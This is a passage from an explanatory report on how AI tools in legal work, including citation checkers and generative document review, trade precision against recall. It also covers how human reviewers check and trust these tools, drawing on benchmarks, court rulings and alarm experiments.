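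Newer models also cite less familiar cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations in other documents, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. An obscure case may fit an argument better than a famous one, but it takes longer to verify. If the person filing the document does not check the citation, the opposing lawyers and the court have to. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own research with public records and found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

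### False alarms and missed errors

The researchers then tested whether AI could do the checking. Their benchmark contains 1,300 short passages, 1,000 of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into half of the passages from briefs. The other 300 passages are statements by language models about what a case decided, most of them wrong. Each checker had to find the errors in 390 passages, using legal databases and web search.

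For a citation checker, a positive result is a faulty citation, so precision is the share of its warnings that are justified, and recall is the share of faulty citations that it finds. A checker with low recall leaves unsupported material in the brief. The litigator in the earlier example wanted high precision from a tool that extracts quotations, but should want high recall from a tool that checks them.

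GPT-5 had the highest recall, 84.4%, with 40.8% precision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, had 62.8% recall and 76.1% precision. This is what each checker would leave a reviewer for every 100 real errors:

| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 65 | 35 | 160 |
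| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 33 | 329 |

Qwen and Gemini find slightly more errors than Claude Code but raise many more false alarms. The choice between GPT-5 and Claude Code is less obvious. GPT-5 finds about 22 more errors than Claude Code and raises 103 more false alarms, or nearly five for each additional error. Claude Code scores higher on F1 (68.8% against 55.0%), but GPT-5 scores higher on F2 (70% against 65%). Claude Code used its own software for planning and searching, so these results compare whole systems as well as models.

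About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, far more than in most real briefs. If only 5% did, and each checker flagged correct citations as often as it did in the test, GPT-5 would raise about 760 false alarms for every 100 errors and Claude Code about 120. Precision would fall to 10% for GPT-5 and 34% for Claude Code, and GPT-5 would raise about 30 more false alarms for each additional error it found than Claude Code. These figures are rough because a checker can flag the quotation and the page number of one citation separately.

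Even so, GPT-5 could be worth using. If dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes, 30 of them take five hours, compared with the 100 hours spent dealing with a false quotation in a filed brief in the earlier example. Berry's approach is to ask how much of the input a reviewer still has to read. A reviewer would read about 42% of the citations to catch 84% of the errors with GPT-5, and about 9% to catch 63% with Claude Code. The false alarms add little work for a lawyer who plans to verify every citation anyway, but a court clerk screening hundreds of filings might only have time for Claude Code's shorter list.

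Better searching would help both the clerk and the lawyer. Without databases or web search, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors, with 36.9% precision. Access to sources raised both its recall and its precision, so a checker can improve one without lowering the other. For Gemini and Qwen3.6 27B, however, access raised recall but lowered precision.

### Why checkers flag correct citations

The false alarms occur partly because free databases are incomplete. CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs the researchers collected. Most of the missing citations use reference numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assigned, so CourtListener may hold the decision but not recognise the number.

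A checker that treats every citation missing from CourtListener as fabricated will therefore often be wrong. Of 1,000 citations from GPT-5.1, 66 would be fabricated. If CourtListener finds none of those, and also misses about 95 of the 934 real ones, only 41% of the missing citations are fabricated. A missing citation is weaker evidence of fabrication when the model fabricates less. Of 1,000 citations from the best version of GPT-4o, 12 would be fabricated and about 101 real ones would be missing, so only 11% of the checker's warnings would be correct.

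The 390 test passages included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The two better checkers looked for evidence elsewhere. For example, GPT-5 could not find "2006 WL 644442" in CourtListener, but accepted the citation after a web search found a federal court document that cited the same case under that number. Claude Code usually searched for the decision itself. This avoids many false alarms, but it may confirm only that the case exists, not that the reference number is right.

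The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the reviewer can look up. Someone with a Westlaw subscription can settle most of these doubts in a few minutes, but a person without a lawyer often cannot, and might delete a good authority because a free checker could not find it.

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were justified. As with the CUAD contracts, some of the errors counted against the tool were mistakes in the test. While reviewing GPT-5's warnings, the researchers found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including misspelled case names and wrong volume numbers, and corrected the reference labels.

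### Which errors escape

The checkers were much better at finding fabricated cases than at finding subtler problems.

| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Brief misstates what the case decided | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

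The first row probably overstates how well the checkers work. To create nonexistent citations, the researchers invented names for the series of volumes in which courts' decisions appear. A language model that invents a case usually cites a real series, which makes the fabrication harder to recognise.

The checkers miss wrong page numbers partly because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Claude Code missed 37 of every 100 errors, and roughly 15 of those were wrong page numbers. GPT-5 missed 16 of every 100, and roughly 8 of those were wrong page numbers. A wrong page number wastes a reader's time but rarely changes an argument, so the more serious misses number about 22 per 100 errors for Claude Code and 8 for GPT-5.

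Most of the serious missed errors misstate what a case decided. Checking that a source exists is easier than checking that it supports the statement, as in the debate among copies of one model described earlier.

Some misses were due more to how the checker ran than to its legal judgement. The researchers traced 36.7% of the GPT-5 misses they examined to a limit of 30 steps per passage, and another 30.6% to faults such as stopping early or returning output in the wrong format. A higher limit might help, but it would also cost more. GPT-5 already used an average of 15 steps per passage, and the typical passage had only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

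### Checking with the right source in hand

A citation checker has to find the right opinion and then decide whether it supports the statement. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests only the second step. Seven models received the full text of a decision by New York's highest court with one short claim about it, and had to classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The test contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions.

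Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, and five of the other six models reached at least 90%. Together, the seven models wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported claims. At that rate, if 5% of the claims in a document had no support in the source, a checker would raise about one false alarm for every two errors it found. Based on the Princeton results, GPT-5 would raise about nine false alarms per error found in the same document, and Claude Code about two. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty in checking citations comes from finding the source.

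The models were worse at noticing missing support than at noticing contradictions. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address and 4.3% of those it contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8% of the unaddressed claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7%. Without Llama, the average for these claims would be about 10%. On average, the models did worst on claims that brought in a plausible precedent the decision never mentioned.

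In the contract tests, models also failed to recognize when text was absent, and returned clauses that did not exist. A model can reject a contradicted claim by pointing to the sentence that contradicts it, but to reject a claim the document does not address, it has to conclude from the whole document that nothing supports the claim. A checker can therefore have the same weakness as the tool whose output it checks.

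Some wrongly accepted claims would not mislead a lawyer. Most models accepted a claim that described a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision cited only the statute's number, but the statute does cover that offence. Demir and Canbaz count accepting the claim as an error because the description does not appear in the decision. They are right by the strict standard for extraction, but a lawyer would probably find the plain-English description useful.

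A language model wrote the test claims, so the results may not apply to mistakes in real briefs. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, may have had an advantage because it had extracted the real examples on which the claims were based.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because their mistakes often differ. All seven models erred together on only eight of the 3,396 claims, so a reviewer who checked every claim that at least one model rejected would leave at most eight unsupported claims unchecked. There would be more false alarms, but even if no two models wrongly rejected the same claim, the reviewer would have to check no more than about 15% of the supported claims.

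## Document review in litigation: the case for recall

Long before language models existed, lawyers reviewing documents for litigation accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. In a US lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other. The recipient searches its own files and hands over the responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the request. The search can cover millions of emails and attachments. The requesting side sees only what it receives, so it cannot directly tell what is missing.

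In the contract examples, the buyer's lawyers bore the consequences of both kinds of error. In litigation, each kind largely affects a different party. A false positive wastes the producing party's time and may disclose something it could have withheld. A missed document mostly harms the opponent, who may never learn that it exists. A producing party that considered only its own interests would therefore tend to favour precision, so the pressure for recall has to come from procedural rules and the courts. The federal rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the needs of the case, and recall is the closest measure of that duty.

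### From keyword searches to trained software

The best-known evidence that lawyers overestimate their recall is an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985. Experienced legal practitioners ran keyword searches on documents they knew well and believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive ones, but they were finding about 20%. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the experiment in a guide to checking AI-assisted review, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

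Even people who read every document miss relevant ones. The guide cites a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) offered an alternative. In early TAR, lawyers label a set of example documents, and software learns from them to score the rest for relevance. The lawyers then test the software on a separate set that they labelled but did not use for training. Later systems use continuous active learning, in which the software learns from each reviewer decision and keeps moving the documents most likely to be relevant to the top of the queue.

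In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR). He relied on studies of its accuracy and on the quality checks the producing party planned. Later courts generally let the producing party choose its method as long as the process was reasonable.

Lawyers often treat recall of 70% to 75% as acceptable, but the guide rejects any fixed target. It notes that a review with 95% recall and 10% precision returns nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one, which may be more than a routine case justifies.

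### Estimating what the review left out

Nobody can calculate recall exactly without knowing how many responsive documents exist, which is what the review is trying to find out. Lawyers therefore estimate it from samples. One common method uses elusion, the share of responsive documents among those that the review discarded:

Recall = 1 − (elusion × documents discarded) / (all responsive documents)

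In the guide's example, a collection of one million documents contains 100,000 responsive ones. The review returns 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are responsive. The other 45,000 responsive documents are among the 900,000 it discards. Recall is therefore 55%, even though elusion is only 5%.

The recall estimate becomes very uncertain when responsive documents are rare. In another of the guide's examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive, and the review discards 491,500. Reviewers check 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten responsive ones. The recall estimate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the figure of 10,000, which also comes from a sample. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, a random sample would need to include about 385 responsive documents, or more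 than 19,000 documents in total at this prevalence.

A review can miss many responsive documents even when a sample of its discards contains none. If reviewers check 300 discarded documents and find none responsive, they can be 95% confident that elusion, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, is below about 1%. But 1% of the 491,500 discarded documents is 4,915, so recall could be as low as 51%.

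Litigators give priority to recall, which is harder to estimate than precision. To estimate precision, reviewers only have to sample what the tool returned.

### Generative review against a team of lawyers

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. The first used Relativity aiR for Review, a generative AI tool that labels each document based on a lawyer's prompt describing what is responsive. The second was a conventional managed review, in which active learning software ranked the documents and a team of 24 people decided which were responsive.

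The task was deliberately difficult. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence of compliance with federal requirements, or of violation or reckless disregard of them, and mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. An expert who had not seen the AI's results coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. These counts follow from the published rates.

| In the sample of 1,000 | Generative review | Managed review |
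|---|---|---|
| Documents returned | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 | 47 |
| False positives | 160 | 73 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Generative review found 17 more responsive documents than managed review and returned 87 more irrelevant ones, or about five for each extra responsive document. Managed review has the higher F1 (48.7% against 43.1%), but generative review has the higher F2 (62.0% against 57.0%), which gives recall more weight than precision. Across the whole collection, generative review would find about 765 more responsive documents and return about 3,900 more irrelevant ones. Redgrave argues that this trade-off is often worthwhile in high-stakes matters, where a single missed document can change a case.

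The sample is small for estimating recall. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzes Redgrave's data and gives 95% confidence intervals of 78% to 94% for generative review and 52% to 75% for managed review. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference in labour was much larger. Generative review took about 18 hours of attorney time and managed review about 1,123. If those 1,123 hours cover the 34,409 documents that the team coded in its main review, each document took about two minutes. At that speed, checking all of the roughly 10,000 documents that generative review returned would take about 340 hours, so making up for its lower precision would take less than a third of the time it saved.

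Software fees are a separate cost. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 23 respondents priced both generative review and attorney review, and 18 of them put generative review in a lower price band per document.

The study also shows how a routine check can miss most of a review's errors. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the managed team ran the usual check, sampling the documents its ranking software had discarded, and the result suggested a recall of 100%. The expert's random sample put recall at 64%. According to Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software had put forward about 71 of the 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample, but human reviewers then rejected about 24 of them. A sample of the software's discards cannot detect those errors. The guide by Ahmadia and colleagues recommends a random sample of everything reviewed, which would include the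 documents the reviewers wrongly rejected.

### The reanalysis

Cormack and Grossman's main objection is that the two processes used different final steps. Managed review counted a document as responsive only if a human reviewer agreed with the software, while generative review treated the tool's label as final. They recalculated recall with the same final step for both.

| Who makes the final decision | Generative review, recall | Active learning, recall |
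|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

In Redgrave's headline comparison, generative review without human reviewers has higher recall than active learning with human reviewers. When the two methods are compared on the same task, generative review no longer has higher recall.

Adding the human reviewers cut the recall of generative review from 88% to 59.5%. Those reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no process that gave them the final decision could have had a recall above 66%. This complicates the premise that lawyers should check every item a tool returns, because checkers who disagree with the person whose opinion counts remove true items as well as false ones.

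The active learning software had put forward 76% of the collection to reach the 97.2%, which works out to a precision of about 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that using the software this way would probably be disproportionate.

Cormack and Grossman's comparison with an older method, S-CAL, is more useful. They trained S-CAL on the human reviewers' decisions for only 2,000 documents, and it roughly matched generative review. At two minutes per document, those decisions would take about 65 hours, more than the 18 hours for generative review but far less than 1,123. S-CAL also lets lawyers choose their own balance between recall and precision. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable settings for aiR, one that includes borderline documents and one that leaves them out, and no principled way to choose between them.

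Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, so they are not neutral, and the data cover only one case and one set of prompts. Their results still undercut the claim that generative AI is the better technology. They cast less doubt on the practical finding that 18 hours of work with a generative tool turned up more of what the expert wanted than 24 people found in 1,123 hours.

The Redgrave researchers do not appear to have published a reply. Robert Keeling, who led the study, had already argued with the same two critics, Grossman and Cormack, about human review. Grossman and Cormack maintained that manually screening the software's results raises precision but lowers recall. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues stood by their finding that attorney review significantly improves a production. The Redgrave data fit Grossman and Cormack's description well. Human screening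 of the active learning results raised precision from about 9% to 39% and lowered recall from 97% to 64%.

### When reviewers disagree

All of these figures treat one expert's opinion as the right answer. Other qualified people would have chosen different documents. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers consider responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. It converts directly into the F1 score that one reviewer would receive if the other did the grading:

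F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

| Whose decisions | Overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and two later teams, in a merger investigation | 0.16 | 27–28% |
| Retired analysts | 0.30–0.35 | 46–52% |
| One archivist at two different times | 0.60–0.81 | 75–89% |
| Redgrave's expert and the human reviewers | 0.32 | 49% |
| Redgrave's expert and generative review, with borderline documents | 0.28 | 43% |
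| Redgrave's expert and generative review, without borderline documents | 0.42 | 59% |

If a tool copied one of the retired analysts perfectly and another analyst who selects equally many documents graded it, its precision and recall would both be around 50%, even though the first analyst would find no errors. The archivist could not reach 90% when graded against his own earlier decisions.

A precision of 28.6% therefore does not mean that 71% of the returned documents were obviously irrelevant. Generative review agreed with the expert about as well as professional reviewers agree with each other, and better when it left out borderline documents. Disagreement also makes tools harder to compare. If the prompt's writer happens to think like the expert, the tool will score well for reasons unrelated to the technology.

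After the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert the tool's reasoning for 151 documents that the tool had returned but he had coded as not responsive. He changed ten of them to responsive, which would raise the tool's precision from 28.6% to about 33%. Cameron notes that the expert moved another six to borderline, and that nobody tested whether the tool's reasoning would also change his mind about documents he had coded as responsive. The exercise could therefore only improve the tool's precision. Without a second expert, it is also impossible to say whether his new coding was correct or he had merely been persuaded.

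Redgrave attributes the low precision partly to the low prevalence of responsive documents, about 7%. That cannot be the whole explanation. Cormack and Grossman point to tests from 2009 in which at most 1.5% of documents were relevant, yet precision was between 67% and 88%. The topics in those tests may have been easier to define.

### A misclassified document is not a fabrication

A document that a review tool wrongly labels responsive is a false positive but not a fabrication, because the document is real and anyone can read it and disagree with the label. An invented liability cap corresponds to no text in the contract. Precision is also better defined for fabricated extractions than for document review, since two lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether an email is responsive but should not disagree about whether a contract contains a sentence presented as a quotation from it.

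*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, a case study by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues in the Florida journal's conference issue, shows clearly what false positives look like in document review. The team ran aiR on 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Two lawyers who had led the original review coded the whole sample and found 559 responsive documents.

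The tool labelled 554 documents as responsive, 469 of them correctly, for a precision of 84.7% and a recall of 83.9%. It labelled another 368 as borderline. Including them would add 69 responsive documents and 299 false positives, raising recall to 96.2% and lowering precision to 58.4%. That is about four false positives for each extra responsive document, close to the five in the Redgrave comparison.

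These results look much better than those from the opioid documents, but 35% of this sample was responsive. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 7.3%, precision would be about 45% without the borderline documents and 17% with them. Reviewers from the original matter also helped refine the prompt before other reviewers from that matter set the reference labels, which probably brought the tool's standard for responsiveness closer to the one used for grading. The tool used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old.

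Keeling and colleagues also asked the tool to tag documents by issue. For one issue, which covered only 2023, it found all 17 relevant documents but also returned 76 irrelevant ones, largely because it did not have access to the documents' dates. A date filter could remove many of these false positives with little loss of recall, but no such filter exists for invented clauses.

In the case study, the software reported an error for one document because it could not find the model's citation in the document's text. Keeling and colleagues describe this as a potential hallucination. This single case shows only what the software's own check caught. They did not separately measure how often the tool's explanations were wrong.

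Cameron makes a similar point about the Redgrave study, which tested yes-or-no labels but not summaries, chronologies or privilege logs. The case for recall in document review depends on false positives being real documents that a reviewer can usually reject in a couple of minutes. That case also applies to a tool that highlights passages for a lawyer to read, but it applies less well to one that writes out a liability cap or a quotation, where errors are harder to spot.

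### What the other side is entitled to know

At a 2026 industry conference, Peck, by then a lawyer at DLA Piper, played the judge in a mock hearing on generative review. He approved the review because of its validation statistics. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected that recall and precision measure whether a tool retrieves the right documents, not whether it interprets them correctly.

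A real court considered the issue on 30 June 2026 and did not require the producing party to disclose even those statistics. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in California, LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings and then let aiR make the final decision on which documents were responsive. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI for that purpose, although the plaintiffs had not challenged the use of the tool.

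LinkedIn had disclosed that it was using aiR for the final decisions, that it had not trained the tool on labelled examples, and that people would check samples from each category of results. The plaintiffs also wanted estimates of elusion, document error rates and the number of human reviewers. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) gives two reasons why the court refused. LinkedIn had already met the TAR disclosure requirements in the case's order on electronic documents, and courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands for information about how the other side searched, unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the document population, 204,444, which the court considered insufficient.

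Arnold & Porter welcome the ruling because it treats generative review like any other form of TAR. Under the ruling, however, the requesting party needs evidence of a deficiency to get an elusion estimate, which is one of the few things that could reveal a deficiency. The producing party can still volunteer its figures. In their guide, Ahmadia and colleagues suggest disclosing recall and precision with confidence intervals, because openness makes a production easier to defend, while keeping the reasoning behind prompts private.

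The court also allowed LinkedIn to apply its search strings before using aiR. It noted that two employees alone had more than 800 gigabytes of data and that processing everyone's files would be disproportionate. But documents the strings exclude never reach the tool, so they don't count against its measured recall. If the strings kept 75% of the responsive documents and aiR found 88% of those, overall recall would be 66%. The plaintiffs had not argued that the strings were deficient, and the court told the parties to discuss them. Blair and Maron's experiment is a good reason to test the strings on a sample rather than rely on the lawyers' confidence in them.

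WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want performance figures to write specific disclosure requirements into their agreement on electronic documents before discovery begins. The most useful figure would be the recall of the whole process, estimated from a random sample that includes the documents the search strings removed and those human reviewers rejected.

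## Experiments and surveys on how people check and trust the output

The harm done by a tool's errors depends on what people check as well as on the tool's precision and recall. In the cost model, a false item did serious harm only if reviewers accepted it, and a missed item only if nobody looked for it. Psychologists have studied both behaviours for decades, mostly in experiments with alarms.

### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

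The buyer's lawyers can trust an extraction tool in two ways. They can act on a clause it returns without comparing it closely with the contract, and they can stop looking when it returns "no related clause". Alarm researchers use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for relaxing when there is no alert.

For a perfectly sensible user, false items would reduce only compliance (believing what the tool returns), and misses would reduce only reliance (believing the tool when it finds nothing). If a tool invents clauses but never misses one, lawyers need to check every clause it returns but can safely believe "no related clause". When a tool misses clauses but never invents any, they can believe what it returns but still have to read the contracts to find what it missed.

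The chance that a returned clause is correct is the tool's precision. The chance that "no related clause" is correct depends on both recall and prevalence. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the invented model gave that answer 590 times and was wrong 30 times, or about 5%. On rare clauses, with the same 90% recall, it would give the answer 765 times and be wrong five times. Lawyers who checked these answers less carefully would almost never come across an error, even though the tool still missed one rare clause in ten. They would, however, notice false clauses every day.

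In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as relying on it too much and disuse as neglecting it. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argue that designers often cause this by setting the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. Legal tools carry the same risk, since precision falls as the thing they look for becomes rarer.

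### What the alarm experiments found

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and they knew which kind of error to expect.

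| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Precision | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Recall | – | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Students' response time to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Students' detection score (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

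Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but students did worse with the one that raised false alarms. They were slower to respond to its true alarms, as the theory predicts. They responded to alarms from the aid that missed events as quickly as they did to those from the perfect aid.

False alarms also unexpectedly weakened reliance. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They kept checking the gauge anyway, and their joystick control suffered even in trials without an alert. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses.

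The experiment is good evidence that false items erode trust, but it was small and used extreme settings. The aid with false alarms gave alerts in 72 trials and the one with misses in only eight, so the interruptions may have been part of the problem, as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge. The students caught 95% of the misses and accepted 35% of the false alarms. A contract reviewer would probably show the opposite pattern, because checking a gauge takes a moment and rereading a contract can take an hour.

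The results of later experiments are less consistent. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images, using software that marked suspicious areas. The study compared two settings of the software, each right on 83% of images.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
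| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Precision | 87% | 79% |
| Recall | 78% | 90% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 81% | 82% |

Participants trusted both settings about equally. The difference in precision may have been too small to notice, especially since nobody told them whether their answers were right, which is also usual in legal review. Participants trusted the software more if they knew its false-alarm rate beforehand. However, the instructions as printed said that the setting with more false alarms might find fewer mines, when it actually found more. The extra trust may therefore have come from getting an explanation at all.

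The software didn't make participants more accurate. They averaged 84% in a later round without it. By the researchers' main measure of performance, they did significantly better without help than with the setting that raised more false alarms.

Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a simulated baggage screening task to try to reproduce the finding that false alarms do more damage than misses. People recognised real targets faster with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but overall, neither response times nor accuracy showed that false alarms did more damage. McCarley was also one of the three researchers behind the gauge experiment.

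Research on driving is just as mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed a warning and others in which false alarms made little difference. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Similarly, the litigator might be less affected by a tool's misses if the tool is so unreliable that everyone still does the reading, but it would then save no time.

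In one experiment, users preferred false alarms to misses. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built two versions of a scheduling assistant that detects meeting requests in emails. Both were 50% accurate, but one was designed to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid misses. According to a summary by Venkatagiri (2020), users rated the version that avoided misses as more accurate and more acceptable. One likely reason is that ignoring a wrongly detected request takes less effort than noticing a missed one and setting up the meeting by hand.

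Together, these results suggest that false alarms damage trust most when they interrupt people or take effort to dismiss. They don't support a general rule that users mind false items more than missed ones.

### How far a gauge resembles a contract

Both alarm monitoring and contract review require people to divide limited attention between a tool's output and the material behind it. Unlike an alarm, a list of extracted clauses doesn't interrupt anyone, and a lawyer can usually spend more than a few seconds checking an item. An alarm is also either right or wrong, so these experiments have no equivalent of the error in the earlier example, where the extracted $5,000,000 liability cap points to a real clause but misstates it.

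The students in the gauge experiment also got faster and more reliable feedback than the buyer's lawyers do. After every trial, a red or green screen showed the students whether they had answered correctly. The lawyers may not find out that they missed a change-of-control clause until a customer leaves, if they find out at all, so they have much less opportunity to learn how much to distrust the output.

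Searching mammograms for cancer is closer to document review, because the targets are rare and the source is complicated. *The message matters* reports experiments in which participants read mammograms alongside software that recommended whether to recall the patient. They missed more cancers when the software had flagged nothing, and raised more false alarms when it wrongly recommended a recall. The effect was stronger when the software gave a message for every image than when it gave one only for suspected cancers.

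This suggests a drawback to the answer "no related clause". It is clearer than a blank field, but it may also make a reviewer more inclined to stop looking. These mammogram experiments did not involve contracts, so the size of any such effect on lawyers is unknown.

Harder tasks can raise or lower trust in automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that people may rely more on automation when a task seems hard, even if they would judge better alone. A junior lawyer who is unsure what counts as a change of control may therefore accept a doubtful extraction that an experienced colleague would reject. But harder tasks also cause more visible errors, which make people trust the automation less.

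### The default-judgment trial

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied how people check AI output in actual court files. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant the creditor's request for a default judgment without a trial. In California, companies that buy old debts must still meet certain requirements, such as providing sworn evidence of the balance owed. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 of these requests to its staff each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

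The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. The court's staff therefore needed help, regardless of the AI's error rate.

In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned the students to a website with AI recommendations or the same website without them, with equal places for each. For each requirement, the AI tool recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gave an explanation and cited passages that the student could open in the original file. The researchers scored the students against the majority view of three trained research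 assistants who had labelled each case.

Students with the tool were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it. Worledge and colleagues report this gain of 5.3 percentage points as a relative improvement of 6.0%. Average time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, which reduced the time per case from roughly six minutes to four and a half. The students' confidence rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

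In this trial, a positive is a decision to reject a requirement as defective, so unjustified rejections lower precision and missed defects lower recall.

| Requirement | Defects | Precision, without and with tool | Recall, without and with tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 41%, 57% | 91%, 97% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 34%, 57% | 68%, 63% | 31% |
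| Amounts match the original complaint | 18 | 46%, 49% | 61%, 94% | 24% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 30%, 57% | 79%, 86% | 30% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 12%, 21% | 50%, 50% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 30% |

Precision rose for all five requirements that had defects to find. Recall rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one, though only by a single case. The time savings for ownership and agreement to the debt could be due to chance.

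Each group made 1,428 decisions. The published rates imply that students without the tool got 167 wrong and students with it got 91 wrong. Of the 76 errors avoided, 68 were unjustified rejections and 8 were missed defects. Precision can improve without lowering recall, as the tests of citation checkers with access to sources also showed.

### How often students accepted wrong advice

The tool made 106 wrong recommendations, and Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of them. They define over-reliance as following a wrong recommendation on a question that an unaided student answered correctly, and they found only a few such cases for each requirement.

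If students caught more than half of the 106 mistakes, they accepted at most 52. They made 91 errors in total, so at least 39 must have come from departing from correct advice. Some of these may have occurred because students ran out of time, since the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. Still, the students seem to have corrected many of the tool's errors and added a good number of their own, much as the human reviewers in the opioid case removed responsive documents that the software had found.

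The reviewers made only 15 fewer errors than the tool would have made alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Their checking took about 14.5 hours, or nearly an hour for each error avoided. That time can be worth spending when an error may mean garnished wages, and the court is responsible for the judgment in any case. But the result shows that human review of a fairly accurate tool can take a lot of time and remove few errors.

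*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that in most studies people use alarm systems too little. As a result, a person and a system together often perform worse than the system alone.

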